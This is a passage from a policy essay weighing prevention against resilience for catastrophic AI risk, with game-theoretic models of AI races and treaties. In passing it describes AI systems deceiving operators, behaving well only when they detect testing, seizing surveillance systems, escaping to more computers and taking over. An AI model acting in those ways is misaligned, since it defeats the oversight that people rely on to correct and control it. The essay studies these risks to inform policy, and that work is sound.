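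If the country repairs broken systems at a rate *r* of 10% and the adversary breaks working ones at a rate *d* of zero, everything eventually works again. If *d* is 5%, the country never gets more than two thirds of its infrastructure working, and if *d* is 40%, it never gets more than one fifth. To keep 90% working, *r* would have to be nine times *d*. The country would gain more from finding and removing the attacker than from training extra repair crews, though a more capable attacker would make both jobs harder.

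How long a country can keep its networks off depends partly on what it stored beforehand. With enough food for three months rather than a week, it can search more thoroughly for surviving copies of the AI. However, a long emergency concentrates power in those who manage it. Gruetzemacher argues that a good recovery must preserve people's ability to choose a different course later, as well as restore the electricity. A country that defeated an AI but never resumed elections would have recovered only partly.

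Stockpiles and survivors help least if people lose control gradually, without an attack. Everyone might be alive and well fed while AI systems ran the government, the economy and the army, and nobody could switch them off. Regaining control would then require people who still knew how to do that work, and institutions willing to let them do it.

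## Prevention, and how it compares with resilience

If people gradually lost control of AI, they might never regain it, even with large stores of food. It would be better to keep dangerous systems from coming into use. Governments could try to stop anyone from building such systems, delay them, require developers to make them safe before anyone uses them, or limit who has access to them.

### How prevention fails

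A ban on building a system fails if someone builds it in secret. Large training runs are hard to hide now because they need whole data centres and a lot of electricity. But suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today, and better methods and cheaper chips cut that cost to a third every year. After six years the model would cost about $1.4 million. Thousands of companies could afford it, and inspectors would no longer know which buildings to watch.

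Delaying a dangerous technology only postpones the danger unless people use the time to prepare. Delay helps most when it lets protective technology arrive first. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom gives the example of laser isotope separation, which could enrich uranium using less energy and smaller buildings. Bostrom would discourage research on it, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. But a delay that applies only to careful developers may just let less careful ones catch up.

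Making a system safe before use is hard because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. Even a well-behaved model can help a criminal whose request looks harmless. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who asks a model for a persuasive email. The model cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, because that information is only in the attacker's other software. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email filters and browsers.

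Non-proliferation means limiting who can obtain dangerous models, chips or knowledge. It can fail through a single theft, since a stolen model works as well as the original and costs almost nothing to copy. It also fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Users can then remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident.

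A licence does little to prevent misuse of an open model. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes. And if one company decides that a model is too dangerous to publish, another can publish a similar one. Özcan and colleagues therefore want developers to publish a model only when they have good evidence that society can manage the risks.

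### When mistakes can teach

Prevention also requires people to know what to prevent. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that they usually don't, and that learning to recover from errors is therefore the better strategy in most cases. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of this and other books on risk, sets out the reasoning.

Wildavsky contrasts resilience with "anticipation", in which a central authority examines each new activity and tries to stop errors before they happen. But the same activity often brings both safety and harm. A regulator who blocks a new drug because of possible side effects also blocks its benefits, and nobody finds out how many people it would have saved. Wildavsky adds that a society whose members never face small risks becomes worse at dealing with new ones. He prefers many independent trials, with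 quick correction of the ones that go wrong.

In Wildavsky's view, anticipation is the better strategy only when people can predict a danger well and also know what to do about it. If a city knows a flood is coming but not which defences would hold, he would still want it to put more into recovery than into preventing the flood.

Short thinks he goes too far. Many hazards that seem new are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, often because governments paid for monitoring before anyone had proved harm. Trial and error may also make people safer on average while hurting particular people, who may have had no say. This is a serious problem with AI, because a company that releases a dangerous model puts people who have never used it at risk.

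The strongest objection to relying on resilience is that some errors cannot be corrected. Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential leave "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to act beforehand. Wildavsky had accepted a similar point ten years before his book, when he and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

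Wildavsky's usual rule favours resilience when a danger is unpredictable, while the exception favours prevention when recovery would be impossible. A superintelligence could meet both conditions. The exception seems stronger here, because trial and error helps only if people get another chance, and they may not get one. Preventing a system from existing also takes less foresight than defending against it, since nobody has to guess how it would attack. People still have to judge which systems could be dangerous enough to prevent, and if they prevent a safe one, they give up medicines and other benefits for nothing.

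Developers can still learn from errors with weaker systems. If a weak model tries to deceive its operators and they catch it, developers can study what went wrong. What they learn helps with later models only if those models fail in similar ways and are no better at hiding it.

### The vulnerable world

In his 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

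The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
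- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

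His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. But suppose a piece of metal, some glass and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have asked other physicists to stop publishing, but they would have asked why, and explaining would have given away the secret. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, scientists elsewhere would have discovered the method. And no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and batteries.

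An AI model that ran on an ordinary laptop and could help anyone kill millions would be a similar problem. A model that needed a large data centre would be more like a real atomic bomb, because governments could control the resources it required, at least until costs fell.

Persuading dangerous people to change their minds would reduce the risk only a little. Suppose 10,000 people would use such a weapon, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is unknown, with its probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000. The number is then as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk by log₁₀(2)/4, or about 7.5%. Bostrom reasons similarly and suggests a reduction of 5% or 10%.

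If a weapon is easy enough to make, states would have to catch every attacker in time. Bostrom describes what this might require, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. States would also need strong global governance, because one country that refused to watch its citizens could endanger all the others.

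Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He says the hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance and global governance, but leaves open whether it outweighs the dangers. A despot could use the tags to crush opposition, and a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Waiting for clear evidence of a threat is also risky, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before an attack. Governments could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but this would also make oppression more likely.

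*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that vaccines, protective equipment and drugs could reduce such risks without a panopticon, which would probably do more harm than good. A state that watched everyone could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and might even create them. The objection is a good reason to try protective technology first, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's case of a weapon that nothing can protect against.

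Mass surveillance of people would also be a risky defence against a hostile AI. AI would have to run the surveillance system, and an attacker that took it over would know where everyone was and what they were doing. As long as dangerous systems need large data centres, inspectors could monitor those instead, which would intrude far less on people's lives.

### Where effort counts

The choice between prevention and recovery depends partly on how likely each is to work. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe starts with probability *c*. Given that it has started, it spreads across the world with probability *g*, and given that it has spread, it kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery with probability *e*. The risk of extinction is

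*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Prevention lowers *c*, response lowers *g* and resilience lowers *e*. "Resilience" here has a narrower meaning than usual, covering only humanity's survival after a global catastrophe.

Suppose *c* is 0.1 and the other two factors are 0.2. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4%. Now suppose that the catastrophe is an attack by an AI far more capable than the defenders, and that this raises both *g* and *e* to 0.9. The risk becomes 8.1%, about 20 times as high, even though the attack is no more likely to begin. One reason to expect a high *e* in such a case, given by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, is that an agent trying to reach everyone can anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them.

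Halving any factor halves the risk, so they advise comparing how many times each factor could be halved with the available resources. A factor close to 1 is usually harder to halve. The table shows this for some invented programmes.

| Programme | Risk without a capability gap | Risk with a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Prevention lowers *c* from 10% to 5% | 0.2% | 4.05% |
| Better response lowers *g* by 10 percentage points | 0.2% | 7.2% |
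| Response and resilience lower *g* and *e* by 10 points each | 0.1% | 6.4% |

Without the capability gap, improving response by ten percentage points reduces the risk as much as halving the chance that a catastrophe starts. With the gap, the same improvement in response cuts the risk by only a ninth, while halving that chance still halves the risk. The improvement in response nevertheless removes more risk in absolute terms, 0.9 percentage points compared with 0.2 without the gap, because the total risk is much larger. In this example, a capability gap makes every layer of defence more valuable, and prevention most of all.

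These comparisons ignore cost, so a cheap response programme could be a better choice than a worldwide ban that no government would sign. Returns also diminish, so once a government has taken the easiest steps to prevent a catastrophe, it may get more from its next billion by spending it on response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend investing in all three layers when the budget is large enough, except in layers that money can barely improve. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, for example, little could stop the damage from spreading worldwide, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and on securing food.

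The formula can also mislead because one measure may change several factors, a problem that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave aside. Suppose a ban halves *c* but drives the remaining projects into secrecy, so that nobody is ready to respond when one goes wrong. If this doubled *g* from 0.2 to 0.4, the risk would stay the same. But when the gap is large, *g* is already 0.9 and can't rise above 1, so the ban would still cut the risk by at least 44%. People who expect defence to fail therefore have less reason to worry that prevention will weaken it.

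Uncertainty about the gap also links the factors. Someone who thinks a small gap and a large one are equally likely should estimate the overall risk as the average of 0.4% and 8.1%, or 4.25%. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 3%, which is too low because *g* and *e* are high in the same cases. An AI that could overcome the world's response would probably also be good at finding the survivors.

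The formula covers only extinction, so someone more worried about a permanent takeover that leaves people alive should care more about *c* and *g*.

### The case for making resilience central

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience and, with limited exceptions, to reject non-proliferation. They call AI "normal technology", a term they also apply to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to remain under human control and to change society over decades, as organisations learn to use it.

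Their objection to non-proliferation is partly practical. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and training keeps getting cheaper. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute draws a comparison with nuclear non-proliferation, which has needed a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no material for AI that could be controlled in the same way, and think restrictions can delay its spread by a few months at most. If a country relied on the restrictions during those months, one cheaper training method could leave it with no protection.

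The comparison is a little too pessimistic about the most advanced systems, which still take huge numbers of scarce chips to train. Toner's argument about costs implies that a government may be able to delay the first system that could take over, even if it cannot stop people from matching last year's hacking models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that prevention would concentrate power. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, most software will depend on those models, and one flaw could affect everyone. Similarly, computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to check whether the models are safe. Governments might start by restricting open models and go on to license research.

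The American government once treated encryption software like a weapon. It restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. If the policy had lasted, ordinary people would have been easier to attack.

Flaw-finding tools, which search software for weaknesses, are cited as an example of how society can adapt. They have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them to repair their own systems, and had the advantage of knowing those systems better than an outsider. But these tools did not choose their own targets or change their plans when detected, so, like this year's breach reports, they are weak evidence about an adversary more capable than the defenders.

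*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), a November essay announcing a new research organisation, describes resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks and says it "must become central". One reason is that Kapoor et al. expect very capable models to remain widely available. The essay makes this case while predicting that capabilities will keep improving quickly. It takes seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, though expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in the group's first tests.

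Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience is neglected because it requires many people to do their ordinary jobs well. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to work together, and hospitals and power companies have to act on warnings. A president can restrict an AI company with a single order, which is quicker and puts the burden on a company that helped create the risk. This explains why governments might prefer restrictions even when resilience would work better, and it is also a reason to doubt that resilience will be built in time.

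If AI became far more capable than its human opponents, only part of this case would still hold. The concern about concentrated power would remain, and might become more serious, since control of the best AI would be worth more. The practical objections to prevention would also remain, because a greater need for prevention doesn't make it easier. But the claim that resilience would be enough would no longer hold. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea of such a large gap. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them, so they have no reason to expect response and recovery to fail nine times out of ten.

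They acknowledge that policies for the two futures conflict. Most of their proposals would help in either case, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more research on risks and more technical expertise in government. Others, such as encouraging competition through open models and making advanced AI widely available for defence, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable for a subsidy or a regulation, which a government can withdraw, but it doesn't work for an open model, because copies stay in circulation.

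Even a small chance of a large gap can account for most of the risk. Using the invented probabilities from the three-factor formula, if there were a 10% chance of a large gap and a 90% chance of none, the total risk would be about 1.2%, and more than two thirds of it would come from the large gap. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this calculation because there is no record of similar events from which to estimate the probabilities, and forecasters' guesses vary enormously. They prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. But by that standard, releasing the most capable models openly is a poor choice, because it could do enormous harm if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the gap.

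### What one country can gain by itself

A country can invest in resilience without waiting for its rivals. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that this would also help it compete. The paper treats AI accidents and attacks as a regular part of using the technology. In the long run, a country gains only the benefit that remains after it has paid for the damage, so the first country to develop advanced AI may not gain the most from it.

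Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that gets advanced AI later but suffers 5% lower costs. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits, and the leader loses $95 billion a year to accidents and attacks, leaving a net gain of $5 billion. The runner-up loses $90.25 billion and gains $9.75 billion. If it starts four years later, its total gain passes the leader's a little over eight years after the leader began. If the leader's costs were $102 billion a year, it would lose money every year, while the more resilient runner-up would still make a small profit.

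The example depends on costs being nearly as large as benefits. If the leader lost only $20 billion a year, a 5% saving would be worth $1 billion, and the runner-up would take more than 300 years to catch up. Jackson therefore expects resilience to matter more as the damage gets worse, especially if it spreads between countries. Countries that never tried to lead could also benefit by learning from the leaders' mistakes without having paid to develop the technology.

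Jackson deliberately leaves out global catastrophes. The runner-up needs years to catch up, and it won't have that time if the leader, or the leader's AI, uses its advantage to take control. But the argument is attractive for ordinary accidents and attacks because it gives governments a selfish reason to prepare.

A country can protect itself only so well alone. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how regions would cope with nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and other global disasters, found no region resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. Some of the qualities that build resilience also conflict with each other, so preparing for one disaster may leave a country more exposed to another.

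Prevention at home may be difficult to enact as well. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 24 American experts in AI technology and policy. Over three rounds, the experts rated 11 kinds of law and policy that might give AI developers reasons to avoid catastrophic harm. The survey used the Delphi method, so the experts answered the same questions in each round and could revise their views after seeing the group's responses.

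The experts were not very optimistic about any of the options. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. Mandatory audits, government restrictions on particular actors and mandatory safety standards were rated lowest. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. As the survey went on, they became more doubtful about the feasibility of most options.

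These ratings combine whether a policy is desirable with whether a government could adopt it, so they don't show how well strict rules would work if they became law. The experts also answered in January and February 2025, before most of the AI break-ins that have since worried governments. The survey is a useful warning against assuming that governments could adopt strict preventive rules, but it gives no reason to think resilience could replace them.

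### When to choose which

Prevention is better than resilience when a single failure would be permanent, when the attacker would be much more capable than the defenders, and when only a few identifiable groups could build the dangerous system. All of these could be true of the first superintelligence. Resilience is better when failures are frequent and survivable, when thousands of people could cause them, and when the same preparations would help in other emergencies. Most cyberattacks that use open models meet these conditions.

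Prevention is only a partial defence against biological weapons. Governments can restrict access to DNA and laboratory equipment much more easily than access to knowledge, but they still have to prepare for the attacks they fail to prevent.

Prevention and resilience often help each other. A six-month delay is much more useful if software companies spend it repairing flaws, and resilience limits the damage if a thief gets past the restrictions. Good incident reports can also help governments identify which systems to stop. Only a country that could survive a shutdown can threaten one, and that threat might discourage an AI from attacking.

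Prevention and resilience conflict mainly over who gets the best models, because restrictions that keep them from attackers also keep them from many hospitals and small companies. Differential access, which gives defenders models that are withheld from others, is a sensible compromise for a model that helps people hack. It would help little with a model that might itself try to take over, because giving that model to more defenders would also give it more computers to escape from.

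Good preparations could also make people careless. If a government believed it could recover from almost anything, it might let companies take larger risks with new systems. Suppose its preparations halved the chance that a catastrophe would spread, from 20% to 10%, but the extra risks doubled the chance that one would start. The country would be no safer than before, despite paying for the preparations.

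## Whether weak defence makes a case for cooperation

A government that expects its defences to fail has reason to want dangerous AI systems prevented, but it may see no reason to sign a treaty. It could race to build the strongest system first, attack anyone else who tries, or leave prevention to other countries. Cooperation makes sense for a state only if its restraint achieves something and it can expect enough restraint from other states.

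### What a country can supply alone

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions add up, so that one missing contribution does little harm. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. His example is a low-lying island where each landowner builds a section of the sea dike, and the sea comes in over the lowest section. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

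The economist Scott Barrett has applied similar distinctions to states. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which presents a talk he gave, uses asteroids and polio as examples. One country with a good enough rocket could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but polio can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it.

Restraint in building dangerous AI is a weakest-link good. If four of five capable states hold back and the fifth builds a system that nobody can control, the other four have gained some time at most. A defensive invention is a best-shot good, because one laboratory that finds a reliable way to detect deceptive AI can give it to everyone. Each country may therefore wait for another to pay for the research. Hardening mostly protects whoever pays for it, so a country can sensibly buy it even if nobody else does. Weak defence matters for cooperation because a state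 that could protect itself by hardening would have much less need of its rivals' restraint.

People are fairly good at supplying weakest-link goods such as dikes, where a landowner who neglects the dike is flooded too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

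A state that builds a superintelligence while others hold back might come to dominate them, whereas a country gains no power over its neighbours by letting polio circulate. Barrett separates agreements about what states should not do from weakest-link problems such as polio eradication, and AI restraint has features of both.

Full compliance also becomes less likely as the number of participants grows. If each of *n* actors complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all of them comply with probability 0.95^*n*, which is 0.77 for five actors and 0.36 for 20. For all 20 to comply with probability 0.9, each would need to comply with probability of about 0.995. This is a reason to reach an agreement early, while only a few actors can afford to build the most capable systems.

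Real decisions to comply would not be independent. States watch each other, so one that sees the rest complying is more likely to comply. If all 20 always followed the same example, the chance that all complied could be as high as 95%, but cheating would spread just as easily.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or race towards superintelligence. Joint restraint is worth 3 to each, in invented units. A lone racer gets 5 and the other state gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend a great deal and neither gets far ahead. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But both prefer joint restraint to a race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

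Now suppose that racing can end in a catastrophe that neither state can defend against, such as a permanent loss of control. The catastrophe costs each state 10, and this replaces the other payoffs. If a lone racer causes it with probability *x*, the racer can expect

5(1 − *x*) − 10*x* = 5 − 15*x*.

Restraint is therefore the best reply to restraint once *x* exceeds 2/15, or about 13%. The table gives a state's expected payoffs at several levels of risk.

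| Risk with one racer | Risk with two racers | Restrain, rival restrains | Race, rival restrains | Restrain, rival races | Race, rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Race |
| 10% | 10% | 3 | 3.5 | −1 | −0.1 | Race |
| 20% | 20% | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1.2 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% | 30% | 3 | 2 | −2 | −2.3 | Restrain |

If the risk is 20% whether one state races or both do, the states are in an assurance game. Each prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do so. If a state thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 5*q* − 2 from restraint and 3.2*q* − 1.2 from racing. Restraint is better once *q* exceeds about 44%.

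If a second state joining the race raises the risk to 30%, perhaps because both sides cut corners to stay ahead, each state does best to hold back whatever its rival does, even without a treaty. A treaty therefore achieves most at intermediate levels of risk, because both states have a reason to break it when the risk is low and neither needs it when the risk is high enough.

Assurance games are comparatively easy for governments. States struggle to enforce cooperation but find it relatively easy to coordinate, as Barrett (2016) argues in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*. They still have to judge each other's intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and advises the United States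 not to provoke it into doing so. An American race could lower each side's estimate of *q* until racing was the best reply for both.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general version of the 2/15 threshold. Let *W* be what a state would gain by winning alone, compared with joint restraint, and *D* what it would lose in a catastrophe. Restraint is the best reply to restraint when

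*x* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

In the game above, *W* is 2 and *D* is 13. The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety who thinks a treaty would require a risk of catastrophe well above 50%. That is true only if a catastrophe would be no worse than winning would be good. Ash's better point is that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, while building a superintelligence and using it may be the same act. If so, a state that held back would have no chance to retaliate. This doesn't change the threshold, because the formula doesn't include how badly the loser fares, but it does make misplaced trust more dangerous.

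### How better defence can restart the race

The risk *x* depends partly on defence. Suppose a race produces a hostile AI 25% of the time, and defences fail against it 80% of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If new defences fail only 40% of the time, the risk falls to 10%, and racing becomes the best choice again. Two states that would have restrained themselves and received 3 each now race, with an expected payoff of −0.1 each. Even with a perfect defence against catastrophe, they would receive only 1 each from racing.

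The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has the same implication. It models two countries that can each develop AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Accelerating makes a country more likely to be first but risks harming both. Suppose it raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and being first is worth 100 more than being second. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 20. If the expected harm to each country is below 20, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 20, they can sustain a normal pace together. A safety measure that cut the expected harm from 25 to 15 would restore the incentive to accelerate.

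This is a poor reason to neglect defence. In the two-state game, if the states were going to race anyway, cutting the risk from 20% to 10% would improve their expected payoff from −1.2 to −0.1. Better defence makes things worse only if restraint would otherwise have held, and the superpowers have no agreement to hold back from superintelligence. The result matters more for governments that already have such an agreement, which should expect better safeguards to increase the temptation to leave it.

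Resilience can also make a state less afraid of a rival's lead. Suppose that falling behind would mean subjugation, worth −5 instead of 0. With a risk of 20%, a state would restrain itself only if it were at least 83% confident that its rival would do the same, up from 44%. If its armed forces, power supply and communications could withstand pressure from a more advanced rival, the required confidence would fall back towards 44%.

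A resilient opponent also makes winning less valuable. If the lone racer's prize fell from 5 to 4, racing alone at a 10% risk would be worth 2.6, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint. Better defence could then lower the risk of catastrophe without restarting the race. The outcome depends on what a government buys, because tools for stopping a runaway AI mainly reduce *x*, while nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack mainly reduce the prize.

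The advantage from winning an AI race may already be smaller than governments fear. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI won't let one nuclear power safely disarm another. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems offline, and the attacker cannot test a disarming strike in advance. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. If Fearon is right, racing to dominate a nuclear rival makes little sense, but the two governments still have a reason to cooperate against terrorists.

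Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster however AI develops, rather than on winning the AI race or slowing it. They want a more resilient AI sector and ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy doesn't depend on a treaty, but it could make one easier to sign by making a rival's lead less frightening.

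### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and have no option to stop. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity *e* measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

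If there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. In this model, then, better relations between rivals make everyone safer even if nobody agrees to stop.

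Information about rivals can make the race more dangerous. In the model, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Inspectors who reported how advanced each side was could have the same effect, unless they could also show that both had stopped. Sarah Kreps worries instead that long uncertainty about rivals' progress leads governments to miscalculate, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer. The model cannot settle this because its teams never go to war.

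It also cannot show whether states would rather build nothing, since one of the teams always builds the AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask that question. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for wanting the United States to race. They then argue that the same assumption implies that the race would be disastrous.

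A nuclear rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack before the project was finished. Secrecy would not solve this, because the lead would disappear if the rival's spies could steal the results, and the rival would have more reason to attack if they couldn't. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would also be terrible, and if the system improved fast enough to leave every competitor behind, its developers would have little time to learn to control it. Even if they did learn, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

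Their argument is strong against people who expect superintelligence to bring total dominance. It is weaker against someone who expects a large but ordinary advantage, although that person also has less reason to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Because such thresholds are low, they think verification could work without being perfect, but the threshold is only as reliable as the payoffs used to calculate it.

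Another of their examples shows how a state might race even though it fears losing control. Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build the system unless an agreement could bring the chance of China building one below 10%.

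Unequal states may need different inducements. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a front-runner and a laggard that can each race or pause. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Their formulas give the following results for two evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and skill mostly decides who wins:

- If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race.
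- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each does best by doing what the other does.
- If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does.

Now suppose the front-runner would win 90% of the time if both paused, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. The front-runner then pauses, but the laggard races, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. So a treaty might have to offer the laggard more than the front-runner, for example a share of the benefits. But a state gives up fairly little by pausing in this model, because it can still go on to win safely, whereas a ban with no end date would be harder to accept.

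Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They point to opinion polls, warnings from leading scientists, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but a government can found a safety institute and still race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view in September 2026 that whoever wins in AI wins.

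An agreement could become harder to keep as the decisive system gets closer. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let countries choose again in each round and earn returns from ordinary progress until that system arrives. Countries can then punish cheating by accelerating in later rounds. If the system has a 10% chance of arriving each round, they can expect nine more rounds of ordinary returns first, but at 50% they can expect only one. The threat of later punishment therefore weakens as the system's arrival becomes more likely, which is when restraint matters most.

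In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. The paper starts with a game in which cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first. Cooperation on non-proliferation can become possible once Root adds dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

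So a large shared danger can make restraint reasonable in a race, even for selfish states. But the size of the danger is an input to these models, so someone who thinks defence will probably work can accept the mathematics and still expect a prisoner's dilemma.

### The interest governments share

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues that rival governments share an interest in preventing AI from taking over. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that countries won't cooperate on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, because they want to use them against each other, but that a country that found out how to prevent an AI takeover would be glad to tell the others, because no government wants one. He compared this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could work together to avoid a nuclear war.

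Hinton is surely right that almost any government would hate to lose power to a machine. In the two-state game, this is the loss of 10 to each side. But a government can dread that outcome and still race if it trusts its own engineers or fears its rival more.

The argument works better for sharing safety research, which is what Hinton proposed. A method that stops AI from wanting to take over is a best-shot good, and a country that found one would have a selfish reason to give it away. Hinton thinks countries could share such methods without revealing how to make AI more intelligent. If safety methods prove hard to separate from that knowledge, each country will worry that sharing them helps its rival win.

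A shared safety method would also lower *x*, so it could weaken the case for restraint. That would matter most if the method worked only moderately well. A method that reduced the risk almost to zero would leave the states with an expensive rivalry, but that is much better than a race that might end in catastrophe.

### When states disagree about the danger

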